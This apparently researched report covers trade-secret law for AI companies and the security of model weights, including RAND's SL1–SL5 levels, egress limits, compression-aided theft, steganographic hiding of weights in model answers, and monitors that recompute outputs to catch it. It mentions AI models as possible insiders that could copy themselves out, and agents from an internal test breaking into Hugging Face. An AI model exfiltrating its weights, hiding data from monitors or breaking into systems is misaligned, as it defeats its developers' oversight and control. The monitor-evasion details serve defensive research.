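The Defend Trade Secrets Act lets the owner of a trade secret sue, which is quicker than prosecution and has an easier standard of proof. The owner must show that the defendant more likely than not misappropriated the secret. A defendant misappropriates a secret by acquiring it when they knew or should have known that someone had obtained it by improper means, or by disclosing or using it without consent. The owner generally has three years to sue from when it discovered, or should have discovered, the theft.

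A court can order the defendant to stop using the secret and to pay damages covering the owner's loss and the defendant's gain. If the misappropriation was wilful and malicious, the court may award up to twice that amount in additional damages. The court cannot bar someone from taking a new job merely because of what the person knows. This limit protects employees but leaves a company little recourse when a researcher remembers a method without having copied anything.

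In extraordinary circumstances, a judge may also order federal marshals to seize property before the defendant hears of the case. The owner must show, among other things, that the defendant would evade an ordinary court order and would destroy or hide the material if warned. The court must hold a hearing within seven days, and a defendant can claim damages for a wrongful seizure. For AI secrets, seizure is useful while the only copy is on a laptop or drive in the United States, but it cannot retrieve a file already sent to a server abroad.

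### Suits between AI companies

Two lawsuits by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, show how much easier it is to win an order against a former employee than against that employee's new employer. In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI, and accused him of copying confidential files from his work laptop. Within days, Judge Rita Lin issued a temporary order that required him to hand over devices and accounts for inspection and barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI. At that stage xAI needed only to show serious grounds for its claim and a risk of harm that money could not repair.

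In September 2025 xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that it had hired a group of xAI staff to obtain source code and other secrets. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint in February 2026 but allowed xAI to amend it. xAI's allegations about some of the employees were serious, but she found that the complaint did not adequately allege misconduct by OpenAI. A company is not liable merely because it hires someone who has taken files. The former employer must allege facts suggesting that the new one encouraged the taking, knowingly received the secrets or used them.

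Such facts are usually inside the rival's systems, and a plaintiff normally cannot demand to see them until its complaint has survived a motion to dismiss. Waymo, Google's self-driving-car company, got further in its suit against Uber over the files that Levandowski took. It had forensic evidence that he had downloaded thousands of them before leaving, but it still had to prove that Uber had used its secrets. The companies settled a few days into the trial in February 2018, and Uber gave Waymo shares worth about $245 million.

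### Does the law cover distillation?

Trade-secret laws apply fairly well to engineers who copy files, but much less well to unauthorised distillation. No American court appears to have decided whether such distillation is trade-secret theft. The owner's first difficulty is identifying the secret, because a distiller receives only the answers that any customer can get, and the model it trains has different weights.

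The next difficulty is showing that the distiller got the answers improperly. The Defend Trade Secrets Act lists misrepresentation, theft and bribery among the improper means of acquiring a secret. It expressly excludes reverse engineering, which is working out how a product was made by studying it, from those improper means. Distillers can argue that they are reverse engineering, and that if breaking a standard contract term made this unlawful, any supplier could abolish the right to do it by adding a sentence to its terms of service.

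AI companies can reply that reverse engineering is lawful only if the access was lawful. Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of opening thousands of accounts under false names, which is arguably misrepresentation. The best precedent for model owners is *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), a dispute about a database of life-insurance prices. Anyone could get a single quote free from Compulife's website, but the defendants used a program to collect millions. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that taking so many quotes this way might be improper even though they were publicly available.

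The comparison is imperfect because each insurance quote in *Compulife* was part of the secret database, whereas a model's answer is not part of its weights. The case would help an AI company more if the distiller had extracted something the company deliberately hides from customers, such as a model's full written reasoning.

A July 2026 decision makes trade-secret claims harder to prove in California and the other western states of the Ninth Circuit. The appeals court overturned a $40 million verdict for Comet Technologies, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Erases Comet's $40M Trade Secret Verdict*. The trial judge had wrongly told the jury that the defendant had to prove that the secrets could have been lawfully discovered or reverse-engineered. The case did not involve AI, but under the same rule an AI company would have to prove that rivals could not readily work out its secret by proper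 means, which is hard when honest customers can obtain the same answers.

Another legal route is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer had not broken this law when he searched a database for a forbidden purpose, because he was allowed to access it. By that reasoning, a customer who uses a valid account to train a rival model has probably broken the terms of service without committing a computer crime. A customer who keeps doing this after an explicit ban faces more legal risk, because in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) the Ninth Circuit found a company liable for continuing to access Facebook's systems after Facebook had told it to stop and tried to block it.

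Prosecutors might also consider wire fraud, which means using electronic communications to obtain money or property by deception. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court held that lying to obtain a contract can be fraud even if the victim suffers no net financial loss, so paying for a model's answers would not necessarily be a defence. A court would still have to decide whether those answers, or access to them, count as property.

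Breach of contract is the simplest claim, because leading developers' terms forbid using their models' answers to build competing models. In LinkedIn's dispute with hiQ, a company that collected data from LinkedIn members' public profiles, the district court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's terms, and the case ended with an agreed judgment of $500,000. But to bring a contract claim, a developer must find the party that agreed to the terms, which may be a reseller or someone using a false name. In 2024 a federal judge also ruled, in *X Corp. v. Bright Data*, that copyright law overrode some of X's claims over the copying of public posts. Many AI developers also defend their own training on other people's published work, which makes them awkward plaintiffs.

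### Late, distant and public

Even when the law clearly applies, courts act after the loss. Ding was sentenced in September 2026, more than four years after his first upload in May 2022. The AI methods he took would have lost much of their value by then, so a competitor who had used them would have had the benefit before the case ended. The prospect of prison may deter other engineers, though a term of less than a year probably deters them less than the maximum sentence would suggest.

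Suspects abroad are even harder to prosecute. The Economic Espionage Act covers conduct in another country if the offender is American or if any act that furthered the crime took place in the United States. But prosecutors also have to get the defendant into court, and the United States has no extradition treaty with China. Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* describes the first prosecution of a Chinese state-owned enterprise under the Act. In 2012 the government charged Pangang Group with stealing DuPont's process for making a white pigment. The parties fought for years over whether the government had validly delivered the summons and whether the Pangang companies had immunity as arms of a foreign state.

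The government won two appeals over whether Pangang was immune from prosecution, and the trial began on 7 July 2026. Six days later, prosecutors permanently dropped the charges without giving a reason. US authorities had been able to arrest Walter Liew, a California engineer who had supplied the technology to Pangang, and a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison in 2014.

A trial can also expose what the owner wants to protect. The Economic Espionage Act requires judges to take steps to keep the material secret, and the public indictment of Ding describes Google's chip designs only in general terms, but the jury, the defence lawyers and their expert still had to examine the documents. A company that sues a rival has to let the rival's lawyers, and often its experts, study the secrets under a confidentiality order. At Ding's trial, Google's security staff also testified in open court about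 how he had got past their monitoring software, to explain why the company had missed the copying.

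## Securing model weights inside companies and data centres

A court can punish a thief without being able to undo the copying of a file, so the companies that hold model weights have to prevent most thefts themselves. Their security used to be hard to discuss, because "strong security" might mean protection from criminal gangs at one company and from foreign intelligence services at another. In 2024, RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* introduced a common scale of five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the kind of attacker that a system at that level should stop.

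### How RAND built the scale

The researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff from frontier AI companies, six government specialists in national security and two specialists in insider threats. They sorted attackers into five classes according to the people, time and money behind an operation. They then listed 38 ways to reach a model's weights, in nine groups, from exploiting software flaws and stealing passwords to entering buildings and recruiting staff. They included a method only if there was evidence that someone had used it against a real system, or if it had enough support from the experts.

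The experts also estimated the chance that each class of attacker would succeed with each route against an ordinary technology company with only basic security. Scores run from 1 (up to 20%) to 5 (above 80%). Bribing an employee scores 4 for the class that includes crime syndicates. Getting a spy hired scores 1 for that class, 3 for a standard state operation and 5 for a state's top-priority operation. Eight of the 38 routes are realistic only for states, so a company used to dealing with criminals may never have planned for those routes.

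These scores are rounded expert judgements. The experts largely agreed about hacking by amateurs and criminals, but they disagreed much more about what states can do and about physical break-ins and attacks through suppliers or recruited staff. Many of the national-security experts told RAND that most of the well-resourced state operations they knew of had never become public, so a list built largely from publicly known cases probably understates what states can do.

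### The five levels

RAND then matched security measures to each class of attacker. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Size of the operation | Main measures it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Encrypted weights, access logs, two-step login, a standard cloud data centre |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights on servers only, hardware login keys, outside penetration tests, security staff always on call |
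| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million | Few central copies, restricted interfaces, approval by two people, staff vetting |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Isolated storage, confidential computing, limits built into hardware, about 100 security staff |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | A fully isolated network or tamper-proof module, armed guards, protection equal to that for top-secret material |

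SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A company worried about an employee like Linwei Ding would need SL3. RAND describes the top two levels more cautiously, saying that SL4 can "likely thwart" its attackers and that SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of its own. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that it would probably require help from national-security agencies.

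The upper levels also require independent layers of defence, each of which would hold even if all the others failed. SL3 requires two, SL4 four and SL5 eight. The number rises because capable attackers are likely to know of software flaws the defender has not discovered. Strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another, so excellent network security is of little use if an intruder can walk into the server room.

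RAND described its lists as a guide, not a complete standard. Its experts mostly agreed on SL1 and SL2, but not on the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

### What others have built on it

In July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the scale to training secrets, with 44 attack routes and five "insight security levels". Most other follow-up work has concerned SL5. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, wants American AI laboratories to have the option of reaching that level. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), one of its leaders, described a group of around 40 people with a three-year goal. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* puts the number at over 50, including chip suppliers and data-centre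 operators.

In March 2026 the group published a first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The draft adds to a US government catalogue of security controls that many high-security organisations already follow, and covers only measures that take years to prepare. The group wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it in place within six months of deciding to. The group thanks OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief among the draft's contributors, but this does not mean that they endorse it.

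The draft covers more than RAND's scale did. Besides weights, it covers research, software, the data that goes into a model (which an attacker could poison) and the model's answers. It also treats AI models as possible insider threats that might sabotage research or copy themselves out, but does not yet include measures specific to that threat.

Thiergart and colleagues mainly consider a laboratory close to automating its own AI research. They expect its best models to be worth more for internal research than for serving customers. That would make SL5 more practical, because a model that customers reach over the internet cannot run on a fully isolated network.

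### Fewer copies and fewer people

A company must guard every copy of the weights because an attacker can choose the worst-guarded one. At SL2, researchers may copy weights between servers as long as the company keeps track of the copies. At SL3, the weights stay in a few central stores, and each new copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive. RAND suggests allowing at most 20 people to make copies, at most 50 to work directly with the weights on an isolated network, and at most 100 to run their own code on them with limited output.

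These caps leave an attacker with fewer people to bribe and fewer accounts to hijack. Some of the experts insisted that weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. SL4 also bars all third-party access to the weights, which would have prevented the LLaMA and Mistral leaks.

Two-person approval is meant to stop a lone insider or someone using a single stolen account. Under SL3, at least two people must approve any change to the code that guards the weights, and the system must not allow anyone to bypass this rule. An attacker who controlled several employees' computers could still propose a change from one and approve it from another overnight. SL4 therefore adds a delay of at least 24 hours, so that other staff can notice the change and block it. For SL5, Thiergart and colleagues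 want at least one of the two approvers of an operation on the weights to come from the most thoroughly vetted group of staff.

### Vetting and monitoring staff

Two-person approval fails if both people work for the attacker, so the higher levels also require companies to vet their staff. RAND's SL3 includes background checks for all employees and extensive screening every six months for anyone with access to the weights. For SL4, RAND recommends a programme like the one the US military uses for people who handle nuclear weapons.

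The SL5 draft sorts every job into one of five sensitivity levels. All staff fill in a disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances. Staff at the third level and above must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. From the fourth level, they must also give notice of travel, and the company interviews them and their referees. At the fifth, restrictions continue after they leave the company. The company rescreens the top group every 13 months, less often than RAND proposed for SL3, but monitors their work intensively in between.

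A private employer can check a candidate's references and public records, but it cannot search an intelligence agency's files for links to a foreign service. This gap is serious because RAND's experts estimated that a top-priority state operation would have a better than 80% chance of placing a spy in an ordinary technology company. Thiergart and colleagues call their vetting scheme the best a private company can do and suggest that adequate vetting may need classified contracts, information from government or new legal powers. Questions about foreign contacts would also affect researchers born abroad the most.

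Monitoring is meant to catch people whom vetting misses. RAND cites a US defence study of employees convicted of taking data out of their organisations. In almost 40% of cases, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. An easy way to report concerns is therefore probably worth its small cost, although behaviour can look more suspicious in hindsight than it did at the time.

### Using the weights without holding the file

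Researchers work with weights every day, but most of them don't need to hold the file. At SL3 even authorised staff can't simply read it, and RAND describes three ways to arrange this:

- Staff use a small set of functions that the security team has reviewed, such as one that accepts text and returns only the model's answer.
- Staff run any code they like on a server that limits how much data can come out.
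- Staff work freely in a room without outside connections, and nobody may carry storage devices in or out.

Reviewed functions are hard to design well. A function that returns a single weight might look harmless, but someone could call it repeatedly to extract the whole model. The closed room suits research that has to look inside the model, but it is expensive and hard to scale. Many existing tools for debugging and interpretability (the study of how models work internally) do not work under any of the three arrangements because they assume full access to the weights. A company moving to SL3 may therefore have to replace some of its research software.

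### Protecting weights while a chip uses them

Encryption protects weights on a disk or in transit, but a chip normally has to decrypt them before it can use them. *Confidential computing* uses hardware to keep data encrypted or isolated during processing, even from the machine's operator. In RAND's design, the decryption key never leaves the protected hardware. The hardware runs only code that the company has audited and signed, and this code can output only the model's answers. An intruder who took over the rest of the server would still not get the weights.

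RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the next step, though it was not ready for everyday use in mid-2024. Current chips still fall short of RAND's design. *CloakLM* explains that NVIDIA's version encrypts data moving between the server's main processor and the AI chip, but leaves the weights unencrypted in the AI chip's own memory, because decrypting them at every use would be too slow. The hardware controls which programs may read that memory, but someone with physical access might still probe it. The protection also covers only machines that support it, so one older server in a group can break it. *CloakLM* says that the protection increases delay by roughly 10% to 20%, and that most models in service run without it.

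Thiergart and colleagues identify further gaps. Memory isolation on NVIDIA's Blackwell AI chips depends on the server's main processor, which gives an attacker another component to target. Manufacturers' security claims also exclude physical attacks. Today's systems cannot prevent someone from extracting data by combining several permitted operations that are each harmless alone.

*AI Security Priorities*, the field-wide agenda published in July 2026, ranks confidential computing fourth in importance and a "tamper-proof secure weight module" eighth. The module would be a sealed device that holds the weights and can answer questions or do limited fine-tuning, but has no way to release them. RAND proposed it for SL5 in 2024, comparing it to the devices that protect the master keys behind secure websites. RAND knew of no working example then, and the 2026 agenda still lists the module as something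 to design and build.

Neither project is among the agenda's six most cost-effective priorities, which begin with a shared library of security guidance. The experts seem to regard secure hardware as valuable but expensive. Three of the agenda's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI laboratories, and the paper discloses that several recommendations could bring it business. Because the disclosure concerns services such as testing and auditing, there is less reason to doubt the hardware rankings.

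### A software defence and its cost

*CloakLM* also presents a cheaper, partial defence for weights in a chip's memory. Software that runs models normally stores the weights in long unbroken stretches and in a predictable order, so someone who copied the raw memory could piece the model together. The paper's system loads the model's layers in random order and scatters them across the memory, while the company's own software tracks where they are. It also fills the connection to the chip with dummy traffic to slow copying.

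The Georgia Institute of Technology researchers who developed the defence tested it on models with 8 to 30 billion weights. They simulated an attacker who already knew the model's architecture. Without the defence, they rebuilt up to 11 gigabytes of a model from a memory copy in about eight hours, but with it they could not rebuild even 64 megabytes in the same time. The dummy traffic increased the time needed to copy 48 gigabytes from about 45 seconds to more than eight minutes.

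When the defence rearranged the memory only occasionally, it did not measurably slow the model's answers. It mainly slowed loading, adding 9.1 seconds for a model with 8 billion weights and 35.5 seconds for one with 30 billion. At the paper's rate of about 1.1 seconds per gigabyte, a two-terabyte model would take more than half an hour longer to load through a single connection, though a model of that size would load through many at once.

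These results show that CloakLM works against attacks its developers already knew about. The developers did not test it against an attacker who had studied the defence, or who kept the scrambled copy and worked on it for months. Anyone who controls the server's operating system can also find out where the weights are. CloakLM would therefore help a company that rents chips in someone else's data centre and worries about the surrounding hardware, but it would do little against the company's own engineers.

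### Isolated networks, buildings and suppliers

At SL4 the weights move to dedicated machines, in rooms without other organisations' equipment. At SL5 their network has no connection to the outside world, which removes most of the routes a remote hacker could use. Thiergart and colleagues design this as one network inside another. Researchers and most experiments use the outer network, which is cut off from the internet. This network contains "weight enclaves", each in a single building, where only tested and signed code may run. A physical limit on outgoing data keeps anyone from sending the weights out over the network, so large transfers require encrypted storage devices.

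This arrangement would seriously hinder training a model across several sites, because the sites have to exchange large amounts of data during training. The draft acknowledges that its rules may make such training infeasible. It also says it is unclear whether any long-distance connection can be made safe from the most capable states, even with two encryption devices from different suppliers.

An attacker who cannot get in through the network may try to enter the building. The SL5 draft borrows the rules that US intelligence agencies apply to rooms for secret material. Such rooms normally have no windows or wireless devices, and pairs of interlocking doors prevent anyone from slipping in behind an authorised person. Shielding blocks the faint signals from electronic equipment, which a skilled eavesdropper can use to recover data. Two people with the highest internal clearance must be present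 at all times, and they escort everyone else. The lower levels are less strict. SL3 involves frequent searches for intruders, for example every hour, and regular sweeps for planted devices, while SL4 bans phones near the machines.

Attackers can get around all these barriers through suppliers, because the company itself brings their products inside. At SL3, any supplier who could reach sensitive material must be as secure as the company. At SL4, devices with access to that material may run only software that has passed a thorough review. RAND expects popular machine-learning platforms to fail this review because they rely on so many outside components. At SL5, the company may use only software it has written itself or obtained from an exceptionally reliable source.

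Thiergart and colleagues also propose that companies test a sample of AI chips before accepting a delivery. They treat training data as another supply that someone could tamper with, and want companies to keep it in a separate area until it passes screening. They acknowledge that no available screening method reliably detects harmful data from a sophisticated attacker.

### What companies say they protect against

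In 2025, 12 companies published or updated documents on how they would manage the risks of more capable models, according to Bengio and colleagues. Most of these commitments are voluntary, and some companies specify more clearly than others which attackers they expect to stop.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's policy for models that need its "ASL-3" security standard, in which the company promises to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The promise covers criminal hackers, terrorist groups, corporate spies, employees and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It does not cover state programmes that develop new methods of attack, and Anthropic expected to need a higher standard for those later. When the company first applied ASL-3 to a model, in May 2025, it also excluded sophisticated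 insiders, so only some employees were covered. The protection is therefore closest to SL3, but with an important gap on insiders, where SL3 is meant to be strongest.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* criticises Anthropic for giving only a vague estimate of the resources it would devote to protecting weights, and calls for a measurable threshold. Without one, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the company has met its own standard.

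The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's levels directly. It recommends SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. These recommendations are meant for the whole industry, on the grounds that one company's precautions achieve less if its rivals do not take them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 requires stronger security for models with "High" capabilities and lists types of control, such as access management and audits. It does not match these controls to a class of attacker, so it is the hardest of the three frameworks to place on RAND's scale.

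In these documents, no company promised protection against a top-priority operation by a leading state. That is consistent with RAND's view that SL5 was not yet achievable, but it means the commitments did not cover the attackers who worry governments most.

### Attackers with AI tools

RAND classifies attackers on the assumption that skill, staff and money go together, so an attacker with $1,000 is also assumed to be an amateur. AI is making that assumption less reliable. According to Bengio and colleagues, AI companies' security analyses indicate that malicious hackers and state-linked groups already use AI tools in cyberattacks. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI models to make poorly funded attackers increasingly capable.

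If an AI model could do most of a skilled team's work for a lone criminal, companies would need something like SL3 to keep out attackers whom SL1 would once have stopped. However, using an AI tool does not by itself turn an amateur into an expert.

Such help would weaken firewalls and passwords most, because a program can attack them remotely. Isolated networks, guarded buildings and approval by a second person should remain more effective, because software alone can't get past a guard or plug in a cable.

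The attacker may also be a model that the company is running. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 came from an internal OpenAI test, and an agent working inside a laboratory may already have some of the access that an outside hacker would have to get. Thiergart and colleagues argue that defences against rogue models and against states largely overlap, since both must stop data from leaving and limit what any one insider can do.

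### Slower research and long preparation

Strict security would slow AI research. At SL4, RAND expects considerably more compromises on productivity and convenience than at lower levels, and wants the security team to be able to veto product decisions. Under the SL5 draft, researchers could not write and run code interactively inside a weight enclave. A company that accepted such limits could fall behind rivals that did not. RAND's experts disagreed most about the measures that would most reduce productivity and collaboration, and their estimates of how large the reductions would be varied widely.

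Supporters of SL5 reply that companies can prepare for it now without yet working under its rules. Thiergart and colleagues point out that a chip's security features have to be designed in before manufacturing begins, so asking for them once the chip is on sale is too late. Shielded buildings and a vetted workforce also take years. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) also included protecting weights among the projects that must start early, and warned that existing AI chips might not withstand attacks by well-resourced states. Nevo calls for a national effort to reach SL5.

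These supporters are a small group whose work overlaps. Thiergart worked on both the draft standard and the 2024 study, and Nevo helped create RAND's scale. Their point about lead times is still persuasive, because it depends on how long chips and buildings take to produce, not on any forecast about AI. The burden on research is a strong reason not to impose SL5 on daily work before a model warrants it, but a much weaker reason to delay designing the chips and buildings.

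Preparation also costs money, and some of that money may be wasted. If the most pessimistic of RAND's experts are right, a leading state that made stealing one company's weights a top priority would succeed despite these precautions. The same measures would still help against less capable attackers, who are far more numerous.

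## Slowing and detecting the copying of weights over a network

An intruder who gets past a company's guards, passwords and vetting still has to get the weights out. Karvonen (2024), in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, points out that this means either carrying them out on a drive or sending them through the data centre's internet connection. A stolen password fits into one message, but a frontier model's weights take up terabytes, and nobody can send that much data over the network quickly without a noticeable rise in traffic.

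### How an egress limit buys time

An *egress limit* is a cap on how much data may leave a system in a given time. It sets a minimum duration for any theft over the network:

time = size of the file ÷ permitted rate

A model with a trillion weights at 16 bits each takes up two terabytes. If its servers can send out no more than 10 megabytes a second, a thief who takes over the whole connection needs about 56 hours to copy it. The security team has that long to notice the traffic and cut it off.

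In February 2024, Ryan Greenblatt set out the idea in detail in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. A device on the outgoing cable only has to count data, so it can work even if an intruder controls every computer behind it. Greenblatt, who claimed no expertise in security, estimated about a 25% chance that such limits could cheaply force thieves to break into the building, and about a 60% chance that they would at least be a useful line of defence.

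Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes "preliminary" egress limits on the systems that hold its weights. Anthropic called these limits experimental, though many of its other new controls followed common practice. It expected the limits to become low enough over time to make it very difficult to copy the weights undetected, which implies that they were not yet that low in May 2025. It did not publish the permitted rate, so outsiders cannot work out how long a theft would take. Other developers may have similar limits without announcing them.

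### Compression shortens the theft

The formula depends on how much data the thief sends, which can be much less than the owner stores. Companies often compress models for everyday use, but only by up to about 4 times, because the model still has to answer quickly. A thief can accept a copy that needs a lot of repair before it works. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) dropped the speed requirement and briefly retrained each model after unpacking it. They reported compression of 16 to 100 times with little loss of quality.

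Sixteenfold compression would shrink the two-terabyte file to 125 gigabytes, which a thief could send in about 3.5 hours at 10 megabytes a second. To make the transfer take 56 hours again, the owner would have to lower the limit to about 0.6 megabytes a second.

The evidence is better for the lower end of that range. The main test used a model with only 1.5 billion weights. After compression to 1.15 bits per weight (about fourteenfold), its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 56.5% to 54.9%. The score of a model with 7 billion weights fell further, from 70.5% to 61.2%, at only sevenfold compression, though that model also got much less retraining. The 160-fold figure for a model with 70 billion weights is based only on how closely the unpacked numbers matched the originals. Brown and colleagues did not test whether that model still worked.

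Larger models showed signs of compressing better, so the owner of a frontier model cannot assume these small models are the worst case. It would be safer to base the limit on the smallest copy worth stealing than on the size of the stored file. Training a model to resist compression made only a 3% to 10% difference.

### Why the limit cannot be tight

A company can set a very low limit on outgoing data for machines used only for research, but a model with millions of users must send out a lot of text. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, say that providers often move hundreds of gigabytes a day. In their example, a one-terabyte model sends out about a terabyte a day, so a thief who could use all of that traffic could copy the weights in about a day.

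A filter would easily spot raw weights in the traffic, but a thief could hide them in ordinary answers, a technique called *steganography*. A sentence usually has several plausible next words, and a compromised server could choose among them to encode pieces of the weights. An accomplice posing as a customer would then collect the answers. Karvonen's filter measures how surprising a text is, so it catches gibberish but can miss carefully chosen, natural-sounding words.

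Brown and colleagues estimated how long such a theft would take for a model with 1.8 trillion weights. They assumed that the thief controlled 200,000 customer accounts and could use a tenth of the data sent to them. Using text alone, the theft would take about 6,000 days, or 188 days with 32-fold compression. If each account also received one image a day, the theft with compression would take less than four days. The assumptions are rough, and the chance of detection in their model does not rise with the thief's activity. But images would speed up the theft so much that it makes sense to keep image generation away from the machines that hold a language model's weights.

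Another response is to reduce legitimate traffic so that the limit can be lower. Greenblatt proposed placing a weaker model, whose theft would matter less, outside the protected area. The strong model would then send only the information needed to correct the weaker model's predictions. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) tested an extreme version in which a small model drafts an answer and asks a large one ten yes-or-no questions about it. The large model sends back ten bits instead of the thousands needed for a full answer.

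Depending on the test, this help let the small model solve between 7% and 72% of the problems that it had got wrong but the large model could solve. The 72% figure is based on only 12 problems, and the small model solved 67% of them when it answered its own questions. Much of the benefit therefore came from the small model checking its own work. The method is also untested on open-ended writing, so it could not yet replace ordinary answers for most customers.

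### Checking answers by recomputing them

Since the text has to be sent out, Rinberg and colleagues propose checking whether the model generated it. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and software then picks one using random numbers generated from a starting value called a *seed*. With the same model, prompt and seed, the software should pick the same token again. To hide data in the text, a thief has to change some of those picks.

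The check has five steps:

1. A trusted system records every prompt and answer, along with the seed used for each answer.
2. A separate verification server takes a random sample of the records, which the intruder must not be able to predict.
3. The verification server runs a trusted copy of the model over each prompt and its recorded answer. It processes the whole text in one pass, typically at three to ten times the speed of writing it.
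4. For each token, it calculates how likely an honest server would have been to pick that token with that seed.
5. It flags the unlikely tokens, and the security team investigates any accounts or machines with too many of them.

The fourth step uses a likelihood because even honest servers do not always produce the same output from the same input. Chips may add the same numbers in a different order, which causes tiny rounding differences that can change which token is chosen when two are almost tied. In the 2025 experiments, only about 2% of tokens could change this way.

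The verification server only needs to check a random sample of answers. If 1% of answers contained hidden data, a sample of 460 would have a 99% chance of including at least one of those answers.

### How much a thief could still send

Rinberg and colleagues define security using a game in which an attacker inside the server receives a random string of *n* bits, which stands for the weights, and hides it in an answer. The checking rule, called the warden, either flags the answer or lets it through. An outside accomplice then tries to rebuild the string. The attackers win if the answer gets through and the accomplice recovers every bit. A warden is (α, ε)-secure if it flags honest answers with probability at most α and no attackers can win with probability greater than 2⁻ⁿ + ε, where 2⁻ⁿ is the probability of guessing the string blindly.

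In practice, the number of tokens that the warden would accept limits how much data an attacker can hide in an answer. If the warden would accept *k* different tokens at some point in the answer, the attacker's choice there can carry at most log₂ *k* bits, which is zero bits for one acceptable token, one bit for two and three bits for eight. A free choice from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens could carry more than 16 bits. The sum of log₂ *k* over the whole answer is the ceiling for any method of hiding data in the choice of tokens.

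The researchers measured this ceiling on four open-weight models, two from Meta's Llama family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family, with 3 to 30 billion weights. Each model answered 500 prompts from real conversations. On the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check cut the possible leakage to less than 0.5%. That would slow a thief at least 200-fold, so the one-day theft in their example would take more than 200 days. But if the thief could also compress the weights sixteenfold, 200 days would shrink to less than two weeks.

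The paper's abstract gives a false-alarm rate below 10⁻² (1%) for this result, but its list of contributions gives 10⁻²% (0.01%). The difference matters because the rate applies to each token. If false alarms were independent, about 5% of honest 500-token answers would contain at least one at a rate of 0.01%, and more than 99% would at a rate of 1%.

### Monitoring without an end date

Even the lower rate would produce constant false alarms at a company that sends out billions of tokens. If the company ignored isolated flags, a patient thief could hide a little data in each answer. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) addresses this problem by combining weak evidence from many answers.

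Their monitor looks for mismatches between the token in the record and the one that the seed should have produced. Honest mismatches mostly happen when two tokens are nearly tied, so a mismatch is more suspicious when one token was clearly ahead. The company first collects answers while it trusts the server, and uses them to estimate a cautious upper limit, *q*, on the share of honest answers with a suspicious mismatch. The monitor then keeps an evidence score, which starts at 1. After each answer, it multiplies the score by

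1 + λ(A − q)

Here A is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 otherwise. The number λ controls how much one answer can change the score, and the monitor sets it before the answer arrives. The full version averages seven such scores, each with a different definition of "clearly ahead".

If the server is honest, A averages no more than *q*, so the score does not grow on average. Like the money of a gambler who never gets better than fair odds, it may rise for a while but is unlikely ever to grow from 1 to 200. The alarm goes off at 200. By Ville's inequality, a theorem from 1939, the chance of ever reaching that score is at most 1 in 200. Allowing another 0.5% for the risk that *q* was too low, the chance of any false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitoring lasts. An ordinary statistical test repeated after every answer gives no such guarantee.

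Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested the monitor on four open models, using 1,000 simulated streams of 250 answers for each kind of attack. One attacker did not know the seed, while the other knew it and hid data only where two tokens were nearly tied. The table shows the highest rate of hidden data they tested for the attacker who knew the seed.

| Model | Attacker without the seed: median answers before alarm | Attacker with the seed: hidden bits per token | Attacker with the seed: streams caught |
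|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 | 0.036 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 10 | 0.046 | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 9 | 0.047 | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 14 | 0.030 | 0% |

The monitor caught every stream from the attacker who lacked the seed and raised no false alarms. A company could therefore gain a lot by keeping the seed on a separate, isolated machine. The monitor mostly missed the attacker who had the seed on two models whose honest answers contained three to four times as many mismatches as the other models' answers. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parts for each token, but four models are too few to show that this design is the cause.

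For comparison, Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues turned the 2025 rule into an alarm that went off at the first token both unlikely given the seed and outside the model's top-ranked choices. The alarm missed every attack without the seed and went off in almost every honest stream. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the 2025 paper left companies to decide how to turn flagged tokens into alarms.

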